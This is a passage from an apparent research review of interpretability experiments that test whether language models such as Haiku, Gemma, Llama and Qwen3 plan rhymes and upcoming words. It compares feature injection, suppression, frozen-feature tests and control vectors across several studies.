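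One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary", and the five tokens whose unembedding vectors have the highest dot product with its vector are all spellings of that word. Its output score was only $5 \times 10^{-6}$. When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair", with an output score of 0.81, produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair at a well-chosen strength and only the word "hair" at a higher strength. The dot product is therefore a poor guide to the effect of steering in early layers, because later layers can turn the added vector into something else.

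Jacopin's "around" feature comes from layer 22 of Gemma's 26, where output features are common, so we would expect it to prime the word by the direct route. The "green" feature in Haiku is more like an input feature, and injecting it next to the output had no effect. If priming explains the "green" lines, it must have worked by an indirect route.

### How priming can reach a later word

Attention can carry part of an injected vector forward to a later token, where it raises the word's logit without activating any other feature. For a single attention head, the change at a later position $t$ is roughly

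$$\Delta \ell_t \approx s\,a_{t,i}\;u\cdot(W_O W_V d),$$

where $a_{t,i}$ and $W_V$ are the attention weight and value matrix from earlier, and $W_O$ is the matrix through which the head writes its result. Hanna and Ameisen count this as a direct effect too, because no feature intervenes. In the acronym example that Ameisen and colleagues traced, features for "Digital" activate features for saying a D, which in turn help to activate a "say DAG" feature. The "Digital" features also have a direct edge to the output "DAG", which runs through attention alone.

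The size of this effect depends on how likely the word already was. Suppose a vector would raise a word's log-odds by 16.8 if applied next to the output, and attention carries 5% of that shift to the end of the line. The word's log-odds then rise by 0.84. A word that started at 10% would reach about 20%, but one that started at $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ would still have a negligible probability. Without baseline probabilities for the Haiku poems, nobody can tell how large a shift "green" needed.

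The later layers may also process the injected state as if the word had appeared in the text, as they did with "primary". Injecting "green" at a line break would then resemble writing "green" just before the new line. The model might continue with grass or leaves and eventually produce "green" without having planned it as the line's ending.

Ordinary text can also prime language models. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven open models a sentence and the beginning of another, then examined how the models finished the second. After a sentence built like "gave the man the book" or "gave the book to the man", the models were more likely to use the same construction. Completions that copied the construction were also closer to the first sentence in wording and meaning, though Pucci and colleagues don't claim a causal link. They also cite earlier evidence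 that language models are at least as susceptible as people to priming by related words. Jacopin injected words into one of the seven models, Gemma 2 2B.

Once the model has written the injected word, that word's presence in the text can prime the model to repeat it, even without the injection. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) classifies a case as improvisation when steering a feature affects a word only from the position right before it. It has a separate category, "Can't Say", for cases in which a future word is already in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to the earlier copy. An injected "around" that the model writes at the start of a line creates the same ambiguity for any "around" at the end of that line.

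A useful comparison would put the word into the text instead of the activations, for example by titling the poem "Green". If the lines then ended on "green" about as often as they do after the injection, the injection would affect the line endings no more than a mention does. A title might also prompt the model to plan, so equal rates wouldn't rule out planning.

### Injecting a word before a whole line

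Jacopin's line-break test, a nearly pure case of priming, resembles the Haiku experiment more closely than his position sweeps do. He cut four-line poems off after the third line, so the models had to write the whole fourth line.

He used four combinations of model and transcoder, with four poems for each of the two Gemma transcoders, three for Llama and one for Qwen3. He ran each poem with three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs. In each run, he sampled 60 lines under each of four conditions (no intervention, suppression only, injection only, and both together), which produced 8,640 lines overall. An earlier version, with one poem and 20 lines per condition, was too small to distinguish a rate near zero from any other rate below 40%.

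The table compares the lines written without any intervention with those written under suppression and injection together.

| Model | Injected word | Lines per condition | Opened with the word | Ended in the word's rhyme group | Kept the poem's own rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, smaller transcoder | around | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 | 220 → 188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger transcoder | can | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 | 220 → 244 |
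| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 | 61 → 70 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | myself | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 7 → 3 |

In Gemma and Llama, the injection often determined the first word of the line but had little effect on the last. Without intervention, Gemma's most likely line for one poem was "Her heart was filled with doubt." With "around" injected, it became "Around the town, she went about." Both endings rhyme with the poem's "about". The Qwen3 result is weak evidence about planning, because the injected word appeared in only one of 180 lines.

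Jacopin used a further measurement to separate two of the indirect routes. He took a line that the model had written without intervention, kept its words fixed, and measured the probability of the injected word in the final slot as he moved the intervention from position to position. Since the text never contained an extra "around", the model could not repeat it, and any effect from the line break had to come through attention.

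Intervening at the line break had almost no effect. In all 36 runs the effect was largest at a position inside the new line. The median probability of "around" was 0.88 at the best position, compared with $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$ at the line break. Across all the runs, intervening at the line break gave a probability between 0.86 and 1.24 times the typical value for the sweep, a difference of at most about 0.2 in log-odds.

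This result is less informative than it looks because the injected features act in late layers. After layer 22, where the "around" feature begins to write, only three more attention layers can carry the vector to later tokens. The last-layer "can" feature could influence the rhyme only through the words the model wrote before it, so its score of 0 out of 720 was almost certain whether or not Gemma plans its rhymes.

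Damage to the text is not a good explanation for the failure to change the rhyme. The repetition checks described earlier found no general breakdown, and the ratio of distinct words to all words moved by at most 0.02. The interventions also did not reliably destroy the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin preregistered twelve comparisons of how often that rhyme survived, and only one passed the threshold corrected for multiple tests. In that comparison, injection alone lowered the count in Gemma from 220 to 164, but the count rose for some poems and fell for others.

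He also calculated the smallest share of redirected lines he could have distinguished from the baseline. It was 1.3% for Gemma with the larger transcoder, 1.7% for Llama, 5.0% for Qwen3 and 6.1% for Gemma with the smaller transcoder. The last figure is higher because "about" and "around" share a vowel, and Gemma sometimes ended lines with words from the "around" group without intervention. All four are far below the 70% reported for Haiku, so a lack of data can't explain the difference. But these limits only account for chance variation between samples. The lowest is for the "can" feature, whose vector could not reach the end of the line.

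### When a repeated word counts as a new rhyme

For Gemma with the smaller transcoder, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 ($p = 0.03$). Jacopin had preregistered this measure, and the increase looks like weak evidence of a redirected rhyme. But under this measure, a line that both opens and ends with "around" also counts as a success, so he recounted the lines under stricter rules.

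| Rule for counting an ending | No intervention | Suppression only | Injection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the injected rhyme group | 21 | 17 | 31 | 38 |
| Last word is not the injected word | 17 | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| Injected word doesn't occur before the last word | 20 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| As above, with no word three times and at least four distinct words | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, with no word twice and at least five distinct words | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
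| Injected word is absent from the line | 17 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule removes 15 of the 38 endings because those lines ended on "around". The remaining difference, 17 against 23, could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.42$). Under the last rule, the count falls from 17 to 0.

Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes the redirected rhymes Gemma produces by itself is true of the totals, but the fall to zero is weaker evidence than it seems. With both interventions, "around" appeared in 703 of the 720 lines, so only 17 could still qualify under the last rule, compared with 715 without intervention. Of those 715 lines, 2.4% ended in the injected group. At that rate, 17 lines would contain no such ending about two times in three. The recount therefore gives no reason to think that the injection makes these rhymes less likely in lines without "around", but it does show that repetition can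 account for most of the original increase.

He did not register the recount in advance and calls it exploratory. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even the uncorrected 38 endings are only 5% of the lines.

Other steering studies face the same scoring problem. Arad and colleagues measure success by counting how many of a feature's favoured tokens appear in the generated text, so "hair hair hair" would score well. To guard against this, they discard steering strengths that produce more than three such tokens per text on average. They then choose the strength with the highest ratio of this count to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model. Each of the four published "green" lines from Haiku contains the word only once, at the end, so repetition within the line did not produce those successes.

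### The choice between "a" and "an"

The tests so far check whether an injection makes the model say the injected word. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a noun's features also affect the word before it. Their 458 sentences describe a profession or an object and stop before the article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is". In 105 of them, the expected noun needs "an". They placed a completed example before each sentence so that the Qwen3 models would recognise the format.

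They looked for planning features on the last token of the prompt. A feature qualified if it raised the logit of the expected noun or of the noun's beginning, or if at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts contained the noun. This rule admits both input and output features. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and raised them to five times their usual activation where it had chosen the wrong one.

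Removing the features made the correct article less likely, and boosting them made it more likely, but almost only when "an" was correct. Models use "a" by default, so they need information about the noun mainly when the correct article is "an". Boosting also helped the models with four and eight billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article without intervention.

A direct effect on the article's logit could produce this pattern. If the decoder direction of an "accountant" feature pointed towards the unembedding vector of "an", boosting the feature would directly raise the logit of "an". Another mechanism could raise the logits of both "a" and "an" whenever an article is due, and the small extra increase would then be enough to favour "an". The model would produce the right article without working back from the noun.

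Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features again while freezing all the model's other features at their original values. The added vector could still reach the output, but no later feature could respond to it. The effects were much weaker, so the vector's direct influence on the output can't be the whole explanation. Removing the planning features did less harm, and boosting them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely.

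Much of the effect must therefore pass through later features. Hanna and Ameisen think these are features for saying "a" or "an", which they found in the models' circuits. The test doesn't establish this, because they froze all the other features at once. Freezing only the article features would show whether the effect depends on them.

A model might also have learned "an accountant" as a single unit, so that choosing "an" would just be starting a long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" because one dog remains. The model is unlikely to have learned "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The frozen-feature interventions had relatively weak effects there too, although the contrast was smaller than for "a" and "an".

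The second task also shows that a model can have a coming word available without preparing for it. The small models did not use the number to choose the verb, but when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the correct number, in phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment supports the frozen-feature test. Steering with planning features often produced a noun but seldom "a" or "an" before it. If the features directly promoted these articles, they should have appeared more reliably. However, the comparison needs a baseline, because nouns in stories often follow "the" or "her", and this alone may explain why "a" and "an" were rare.

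The direct push matters more in Hanna and Ameisen's test of Chinese measure words, which stand between a number and a noun, as "loaf" does in "a loaf of bread". They suppressed the features for one noun and boosted those for another, and the measure word changed to match in up to 52% of cases. When they froze the other features, the effect was still about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun's features raise them directly. An injection of "green" could have raised "verdant" in the same way.

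## Whether the words before the target change to fit it

In backward planning, the word a model has chosen for the end of a line also shapes the words before it. Changing the representation of the last word should alter the earlier words only if the model uses that representation while writing them. A change in the earlier words is therefore better evidence of planning than a change in the last word, because a strong enough injection can change the last word in any model.

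Priming and disruption can also change the words before the target, and one early change leads to others because each new word depends on those already written. When Jacopin swapped line-break activations between poems, the original rhyme stayed the same, but the model began its next line with the word before the other poem's line break 33 times, compared with 4 times without the swap. Counting changed words would have shown an effect here, even though the model was not writing towards a new ending.

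The new words must also make the target fit better. Let $T$ be the target, $c_0$ the original lead-up and $c_T$ the lead-up written under the injection. The gain in fit is

$$F = \ln P(T \mid c_T) - \ln P(T \mid c_0),$$

with the injection switched off for both measurements. Otherwise it could make the target likely after any words at all. If the target is a rhyme, $P$ is the total probability of all the words that have it.

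A positive $F$ still doesn't distinguish planning from association, since "Upon the meadow's verdant" would favour "green" in either case. Grammatical words such as "an" or "like" are more informative because they share little meaning with the noun that follows. The task must also allow the preceding words to fit some targets better than others. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a story that continues with "a small, curious fox". Many animals can be small and curious, so these words are little evidence of whether the model was preparing for "fox".

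### The word "like" in the Haiku couplet

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku writes towards its rhyme by computing a second attribution graph, working backwards from "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features on the line break appeared in this graph too, and they promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suits "habit". They then resampled the whole line, drawing 500 samples per experiment, and its structure changed too.

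This is stronger evidence of backward planning than the injections into 25 poems, because the model activated the "rabbit" features itself. The new wording also fits "habit" better, because "a powerful habit" makes sense and "like a starving habit" doesn't.

Whether the model then planned for "habit" is less certain. "A" is a common word after "was", so Haiku might have written it by default once nothing promoted "like", and chosen "habit" later. Even so, "like" depended on the "rabbit" features, which is backward planning for the original ending.

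The link between "rabbit" and "like" may be a fixed association, since English similes often involve animals. Three of the four published lines with "rabbit" injected contain "like a" followed by an animal, and none of the "green" lines do. In one of the three, "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", the comparison hardly suits the sentence. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this would still be backward planning, but habitually putting "like a" before animals is much simpler than composing a line around its ending.

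### Both versions of a couplet under the same steering

Hanna and Ameisen tested the fit of the lead-up directly in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 first lines on 43 topics, all written by a larger Qwen3 model. The 14-billion model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, and about 80% if only the vowel had to match. The test then had five steps:

1. Keep the couplets that the model rhymed successfully.
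2. At the end of the first line, suppress the rhyme features and boost those from a random couplet with a different rhyme.
3. Let the model write a new second line under this steering.
4. Remove the last word from both the original second line and the new one.
5. Have the model supply the missing word for each version, with the steering on and with it off.

In step 3, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters ended their lines on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. The results of step 5 were:

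| Line missing its last word | Steering | Rhyme counted | Share of correct rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | On | New | About the same as for the steered line |
| Steered | On | New | About the same as for the original line |
| Original | Off | Original | Nearly 100% |
| Steered | Off | Original | Nearly 60% |

The steered lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, which they should have done if the models had written them to lead up to it. With the steering off, the lines still led to the old rhyme more often than not. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models lack strong backward planning.

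But the steering did change the wording. In the two largest models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than randomly sampled lines did. A study that checked only whether the words changed would have reported backward planning in these models.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that the figure of nearly 100% is inflated, because they selected couplets in which the model had already produced the old rhyme. The drop to 60% therefore may not mean that the steered lines suit that rhyme less well. A second unsteered line for the same couplet would be a fairer comparison, since it too might lead to the old rhyme only 60% of the time.

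The comparison with the steering on could also miss a real difference in fit. If the steering largely determines the rhyme, the model may reach it equally often after a well-prepared line and an unprepared one. With the steering off, the last word of the first line pushes the model toward the original rhyme, so neither setting isolates what the lead-up contributes. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, however, the steered lines did make the new rhyme somewhat more likely and the old one somewhat less likely, which may be an early sign of backward planning.

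Their analysis of the models' circuits independently supports the negative conclusion. The larger models showed little visible planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Boosting these features early in the second line made every model but the smallest rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, without noticeable harm to fluency. A model that retrieves the rhyme this late can adapt only the last few words to it.

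### Words injected into simple stories

Hanna and Ameisen next looked for signs that the model prepares for a word a few words ahead. In a small minority of couplets, they had found features for saying a specific word that were active slightly before the word appeared. For example, a "say 'night'" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

They injected such features into 100 story openings from TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories in which a model is unlikely to be planning for any particular word. For each model, they chose the ten target words with the most such features and injected the features at 3, 5 and 7 times their original values. They scored each output on whether it contained the target word, whether it was coherent, and whether the words before the target had changed to fit it.

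In one opening, a girl called Mia went for a walk and saw a cat. Without steering, she "started to follow it". With the "night" feature boosted, she saw a cat "in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

Larger models produced the target word more often and adapted the context more often, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs met all three criteria. This figure averages over the three injection strengths, and the effect depends on strength, so the rate may be higher at the best strength.

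Filtering for coherence can raise the measured success rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 outputs contain the word, 20 of those are coherent, and 10 of those 20 show adaptation. The success rate is 50% among the outputs that pass the filter but 10% overall. Only the overall rate measures how often the injection leads to a well-prepared word.

The filter also favours adapted outputs. When the earlier words don't fit the target, the sentence is often incoherent, so the filter removes many of the outputs in which the model failed to adapt them. A high rate of adaptation among the remaining outputs may therefore result more from selecting coherent sentences than from planning. The overall rate can instead understate planning, because it counts an output as a failure even if the injection changed a plan but also broke the grammar.

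A Claude model judged coherence, with instructions to ignore anything after the target word. One example in its instructions was "there was a day when all the day of day day day", which counts as coherent because the text breaks down only after the first "day". Passing the filter therefore doesn't show that the injection left the model undamaged. Claude agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 examples, and most of its errors were passing incoherent text as coherent.

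Claude's judgements of adaptation were too unreliable to use, so Hanna and Ameisen scored 100 outputs per model by hand. They first excluded outputs that matched the unsteered text up to the target word, since these could not show adaptation. Such outputs are still failures to adapt, so leaving them out of the total would raise the apparent rate of adaptation.

"In the night" is a stock phrase, and the researchers suspect that the models make short phrases ending in the target word more likely. This would meet their definition of backward planning, but only over two or three words. They say they are highly uncertain about this explanation.

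### Lines that lead to the rhyme without the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. Their prompts covered ten rhyme families, which they combined into 20 pairs. For each family or steered pair, they generated 1,000 couplets, 50 for each of 20 first lines.

Their measure of forward planning is the share of steered lines that end in the target family, compared with how often the model rhymes without steering. The two rates were similar in most models. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were poor at rhyming even without steering.

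To measure backward planning, they kept the words of an unsteered line fixed and compared the model's predictions at each position with and without steering. Holding the text fixed prevents one early change from altering everything after it. They counted how often the most likely next token changed, and how often the two sets of probabilities differed by more than 1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

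$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ without steering, and $q(v)$ is its probability with steering. They also recorded where in the line the first difference of each kind appeared.

These scores measure how much the output changes, not whether it fits the target, so a disruptive vector could also score highly. The most likely token can also change when the overall effect is small. In one of their examples, steering changed the most likely token after "Now" from "it" to "all", although the divergence stayed below 1. The steering vectors also differ in scale, which makes it harder to compare models.

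The regeneration test for successful backward planning comes close to measuring $F$. The researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, switched off the steering, and had the model finish the line. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", which it originally ended with "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If it still chooses an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that rhyme. To estimate chance, they counted how often endings from the other rhyme families appeared.

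All 23 models scored above chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme. For example, Gemma2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight". "Bathed in a golden" favours "light" even for a reader who has not seen the first line.

This is the best evidence that the words before the target change to fit it in many models, but it doesn't show why they change. Lines that end on "night" and "light" probably share some subject matter, so a steering vector towards "-ight" may carry a theme of brightness along with the sound, and "golden" might come from that theme. Maar and colleagues replaced training lines when too many ended on the same word, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

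A model that doesn't plan could also score above chance because of where it ends its lines. Suppose an improvising model uses two openings equally often, and an "-ight" word follows the first 30% of the time and the second 10%. If the model ends a line only when such a word comes up, three quarters of its finished lines will have the first opening. Regenerating the last word of those lines then gives an "-ight" word 25% of the time, compared with 20% if the two openings were equally common. The bias should be smaller in real couplets, because metre limits where a line can end and the test includes lines that failed to rhyme.

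In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, the same word that most of Ma and Rui's models relied on. Steering there is much like giving the model a first line with a different ending. The model may then check the rhyme as it writes the second line, without having chosen an ending before that line began. The words before the rhyme would still change to fit it, but that wouldn't show that the model had stored a plan.

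The adaptation may also be quite local. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers examined four couplets at a point where steering changed the wording. In one, the logit for "every" was originally 2.6 higher than the logit for "sun", but steering put "sun", the start of "sun and rain", 5.5 ahead. The two attention heads that account for most of this effect usually matter only towards the end of the line. This resembles the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3.

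These models seem to prepare for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered between "light" and "night" at the line break, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models, such as Haiku.

### Articles and verbs before an answer

Maar and colleagues also looked for backward planning in question answering, using 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", that take different articles. At the end of a question, they steered the model towards the other noun in the pair. In all 23 models, the balance between "a" and "an" shifted towards the article the new noun requires.

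In this design, the noun and the article always change together. A vector from "heart" questions to "eye" questions may encode the upcoming "an" separately from the upcoming "eye", so the article could change without any influence from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's frozen-feature test was meant to rule out such a direct effect in Qwen3. The question-answering test could check for it by steering with a vector averaged over other nouns that take "an". If the article changed but the noun did not, the vector would be encoding the article separately from the noun.

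In a smaller test, Gemma3 27B answered questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. The answer begins "Now there", and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number, so the verb should depend on the number that follows. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never produced the number 3.

When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number 1 in 9.0%. On the question about keys, it produced "is" in 93% of cases and the number 1 in 58%. If the keys question was one of the ten test questions whose answer was 3, it accounts for almost all of the 9.4%.

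Maar and colleagues then added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model never answered 1, so the verb alone doesn't explain the change in the number. This supports the idea that the steering vector contained the answer as well as the verb, though the evidence comes largely from one question.

### Removing a future word from the text

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses criteria based on suppression. A feature must meet two conditions to count as planning for a future word. The first, future-token encoding, requires the word to be among the top tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes. To test the second, precursor influence, researchers subtract a multiple of that direction at an earlier position and let the model continue. The next token and at least one intermediate token must change, and the future word must disappear from the output.

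The paper applies the criteria to the carrot couplet in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which completes it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last token, and suppressing them did not change the earlier words. The researchers conclude that the model improvises, combining sound cues with cues about compulsion from "had to grab it".

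They also ran the method on 60 short programming tasks that the model solves, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one planning case, the model sorts a list by its second element and writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Suppressing features for the coming "1" made the model close the bracket straight after `marks`.

That example shows how little the criteria require of the words before the target. Closing the bracket ends the expression, so the "1" disappears automatically. Any intervention on such a feature that made the model close the bracket would meet the second condition, whether it removed a plan or only disrupted the code. The researchers exclude nonsensical outputs, but an output that changes direction fluently still passes. They never test whether the original words made the future token more likely.

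A case from the base version of the model is harder to attribute to damage. For a formula involving the factor $n+2$, the model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, and damage would rarely correct an answer.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Representation changed | What the lead-up must do | Conclusion |
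|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | The model's own "rabbit" features | Change to suit another ending | Haiku plans the couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | Features for rhyme sounds | Favour the new rhyme more than the original line does | Little backward planning up to 14 billion parameters |
| Hanna and Ameisen, stories | Features for saying one word | Look adapted to human judges | At most 10% of outputs meet all criteria |
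| Maar and colleagues | Average difference between rhyme families | Lead to the rhyme more often than chance, without the first line | Planning in all 23 models |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Features that promote a specific future word | Change when the features are suppressed | Gemma 2 2B improvises the couplet |

The results for Qwen3 may be compatible. Maar and colleagues test whether the lead-up favours the rhyme at all, and with 1,000 couplets per condition they can detect a slight preference. Hanna and Ameisen test whether steering makes the lead-up noticeably better for the new rhyme while the steering is still pushing towards it. A model that adapts only the last few words before the rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second.

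The disagreement about Gemma 2 2B depends on what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues include it among the models that plan, based on evidence about rhyme families. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* looks for a feature that favours the exact word "habit". It found features for sounds such as "et" in the circuit, but a sound feature qualifies only if its decoder direction also points at that word. A model that prepares for a sound and selects the word at the end would therefore count as planning in the first study and improvising in the second. The negative result also comes from a single couplet, whereas an average over thousands of lines can be above chance even if the model improvises many of them.

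Scoring the same lines with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves. Researchers could take the steered couplets from Hanna and Ameisen's test, delete the first lines, switch off the steering, and compare how often the models produce the new rhyme after the steered and unsteered lead-ups. If they did so more often after the steered ones, the Qwen3 models were preparing for the rhyme and the original comparison missed it.

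## Control injections: unrelated words, random directions and untrained networks

Most of the tests so far compare the text a model writes under an injection with the text it writes without one. A difference shows that the added vector changed the line, but not which property of the vector caused the change. The word the vector represents may have mattered, or any learned feature or any vector of the same length might have had the same effect. Control injections change one of these properties and keep the others.

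| Control | What changes | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The direction | General disruption by a vector of that size | Priming, because a random direction favours no particular word |
| Random feature | The choice of feature | That any learned direction would do | Priming by the chosen word |
| Unrelated word | The word's fit with the poem | That the word succeeds only because the poem already favours it | Whether the model selects a word by itself |
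| Random or shuffled weights | The trained network | That the procedure creates the effect by itself | Every explanation that depends on training, including priming |

Random directions are most useful as controls when an intervention is claimed to remove a behavior. If injecting a random vector at the line break removed the ending "rabbit" as often as suppressing the "rabbit" features does, the suppression result would not be evidence of a plan.

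Random directions are less useful as controls for the claim that an injection makes a specific new word appear. According to Ma and Rui, activations in Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 coordinates, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{5376} \approx 0.014$ with any given unembedding vector. Even the best aligned of the model's 262,208 tokens would reach only about 0.07 if the unembedding vectors pointed in unrelated directions. When a rhyme feature produces its word and random directions don't, the difference may only reflect the feature's alignment with that word's unembedding vector.

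Ma and Rui ran two controls of this kind, replacing the activation at the last word of the first line with either a vector of zeros or an activation from a sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Neither produced the new rhyme often in any layer (the 95% upper limit was 17%), whereas activations from a poem with the new rhyme reached 96% in Gemma 3 27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. Those peaks come from a single pair of prompts, while the control results pool several pairs. The controls show that damaging the activation doesn't produce the new rhyme, but few people would have expected it to. It would be more informative to know how often the models still produced the old rhyme under these controls.

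### A word that fits neither rhyme nor topic

In the carrot couplet, "habit" rhymes with "grab it", while "piano" fits neither the rhyme nor the topic. A researcher could inject each word at the same line break and compare how often the next line ends with the injected word.

Suppose the model ends the line on "piano" as often as on "habit". If the earlier words in the line also lead up to "piano", this is good evidence that the model can compose towards a word, because nothing in the first line suggests a piano. If they don't, the result shows only that the injected signal lasts to the end of the line.

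If unsuitable words work as well as suitable ones when injected, that doesn't support the claim that the model normally plans a word, because the researcher chose the word and the later layers used it even though the model was unlikely to choose it. The result doesn't count against the claim either. If a model stored its chosen word at the line break and later layers simply read it, both kinds of word would work equally well.

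A higher success rate for "habit" would also be hard to interpret, because a suitable word is already more likely before the injection. Suppose "habit" starts at 2% and "piano" at 0.01%, and each injection raises its word's log-odds by 6. "Habit" then reaches 89% and "piano" 4%. If the increase is 14, both exceed 99% and the difference almost disappears. The comparison therefore needs baseline probabilities and an injection strength at which neither word is close to 0% or 100%.

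Lindsey and colleagues tested Haiku on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the only words they injected were "rabbit" and "green". Neither word rhymes in the four poems they print, so the test is close to an unrelated-word condition, but it has no suitable word for comparison. They report a single success rate of 70% for both words together. This rate is therefore evidence of what Haiku can do with a supplied word, and the fluent "green" lines suggest that this may include some composing. The suppression of "rabbit" features that the model had activated itself is still better evidence of what Haiku does without help.

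The same kind of test gave weaker results in Qwen3. When Hanna and Ameisen injected words into simple stories that did not require them, at most 10% of outputs were coherent and adapted to the injected word.

Maar and colleagues also steered models towards nouns on neutral questions, where the effect was stronger in instruction-tuned models. This is an easier test than steering towards an unrelated word in a couplet, because a neutral question presumably has no strong competing answer.

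### What a control vector has to match

Vector length is the easiest property to match. If the control direction is $d_c$, its strength should be

$$s_c = s\,\frac{|d|}{|d_c|}.$$

Using the same multiplier for both is not enough, because the decoder directions of different features differ in length.

Matching the direct effect on the output is harder. Near the output, an injection changes the log-odds of its word by about $s\,d\cdot(u_w-\bar{u})$, as explained in the section on priming. With the strength $s$ fixed by the length, this change depends on how closely each feature points at its word. A feature that points only loosely at "piano" may fail for that reason alone.

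One solution is to construct a vector that keeps the direct push and randomises the rest. Let $\hat{u}$ be the unit vector along $u_w-\bar{u}$, $d_\perp$ the part of $d$ at right angles to it, and $q$ a random unit vector also at right angles to $\hat{u}$. Then

$$d_c = (d\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u} + |d_\perp|\,q$$

has the same length as $d$ and the same direct effect. If $d_c$ produced "green" as often as the real feature, with an equally good lead-up, the direct push would be enough to explain the result. For an injection at a line break, the researcher would have to match the push that attention carries to the end of the line instead.

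Word frequency matters because some injections make common words more likely in general. The best way to match the control word to the target word is by their probabilities in that position before the injection. The two words should also be the same part of speech, since an adjective and a preposition fit into a line differently.

The control also has to use the same number of features, because each extra feature usually lengthens the total vector. Jacopin suppressed two features with the smaller Gemma transcoder, three in each Qwen3 combination and four in Llama, so each combination needs its own control.

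Finally, the comparison would be fairer if the control features came from the same list as the real one. Jacopin's "around" feature came from a list of 287 features that point at ordinary English words, and a feature drawn from the whole transcoder may not point clearly at any word.

### Random features and directions in small open models

Jacopin ran random controls in the three combinations of model and transcoder with the largest effects. In each, he replaced the injected feature with 10 random features from the same layer, then with 10 random directions of the same length. He kept the suppressed features and the strength unchanged and repeated the intervention at every position. For the random features, he also measured the probability of each feature's own word, meaning the token its decoder direction promotes most.

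| Model | Injected word | Its highest probability | Highest probability of any random feature's own word | Random features with a peak at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | around | 0.48 | 0.0000036 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 0.85 | 0.0029 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | myself | 0.009 | 0.0023 | 6 of 10 |

The remaining random features had no peak anywhere. Only the height of the peak distinguishes the rhyme features, as noted in the section on position sweeps. In Gemma, the chosen feature's word became more than 100,000 times as likely as the most successful random feature's word. The ratio was about 300 in Llama but only four in Qwen3-0.6B, so Jacopin doesn't count the Qwen result as evidence that the specific feature mattered.

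The gap looks much smaller in relative terms. Some random features made their own word up to a million times more likely, a larger increase than the 806,260-fold one for "that" in Llama. These words still had low probabilities after injection because they were almost impossible in the poem to begin with. The controls therefore differ from the chosen features both in how well the word fits the slot and in how strongly the feature promotes it.

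None of the 60 random draws raised the probability of the original target word above 0.00007. In Gemma, none made "around" even ten times more likely, whereas the "around" feature made it ten million times more likely. Since the suppression was the same in every draw, neither suppression nor a general push can explain that rise.

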